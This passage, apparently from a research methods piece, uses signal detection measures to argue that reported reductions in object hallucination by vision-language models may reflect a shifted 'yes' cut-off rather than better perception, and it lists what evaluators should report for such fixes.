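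For the attention change, Yin and colleagues' data give slopes of 0.77, 0.77 and 0.73 on the three sets. Applied to Chan and colleagues' unmodified hit rates, these slopes predict new hit rates of 81.3%, 80.4% and 80.1%. The actual rates were 80.7%, 80.7% and 80.6%. A higher cut-off therefore explains nearly all of the rise in d′, including the rise on the adversarial set, where the interval excludes zero. The two studies used different prompts and had different baselines, so the slopes may not transfer exactly, but they are enough to show that better perception isn't needed to explain the rise.

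Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can avoid most of this uncertainty by comparing the area under the ROC curve before and after the fix.

### What to report for a fix

1. **The same settings for both versions.** The decoding method, prompt, numerical precision and way of reading the answers should all match, and one baseline should use greedy decoding. When Jayakumar and Thilak compared the wrong tokens, F1 on the adversarial set moved by 6.1 points, more than the gain that five of the six papers they surveyed report for that set.
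2. **H, F, d′ and c before and after, for each set of absent objects.** The intervals should come from resampling images, with both versions' answers drawn together.
3. **The answers changed in each direction.** This takes four counts, "no" to "yes" and "yes" to "no" for present and for absent probes. A net gain of 130 hits could mean 130 repaired misses, or 230 repaired misses and 100 new ones. Jayakumar and Thilak's counts for their faulty reading are a good model: of the 924 answers it turned from "no" to "yes", 264 became right and 660 became wrong. A constant shift changes answers in only one direction, so a one-way pattern suggests that the cut-off has moved.
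4. **A constant-shift control.** On half of the images, the evaluator finds the constant that gives the unmodified model the same false-alarm rate as the fixed one. The two versions' hit rates are then compared on the other half, after checking that their false-alarm rates still match. The constant has to be found separately for each model, because the scale of the log-odds varies. In Laubrock's tests, they spread more widely across similar texts in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions. If the probabilities aren't available, a sentence such as "Answer Yes if possible" is a rougher substitute.

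If the model with the fix has a clearly higher hit rate than the control at the same false-alarm rate, a change in the cut-off for answering "yes" can't explain the gain.
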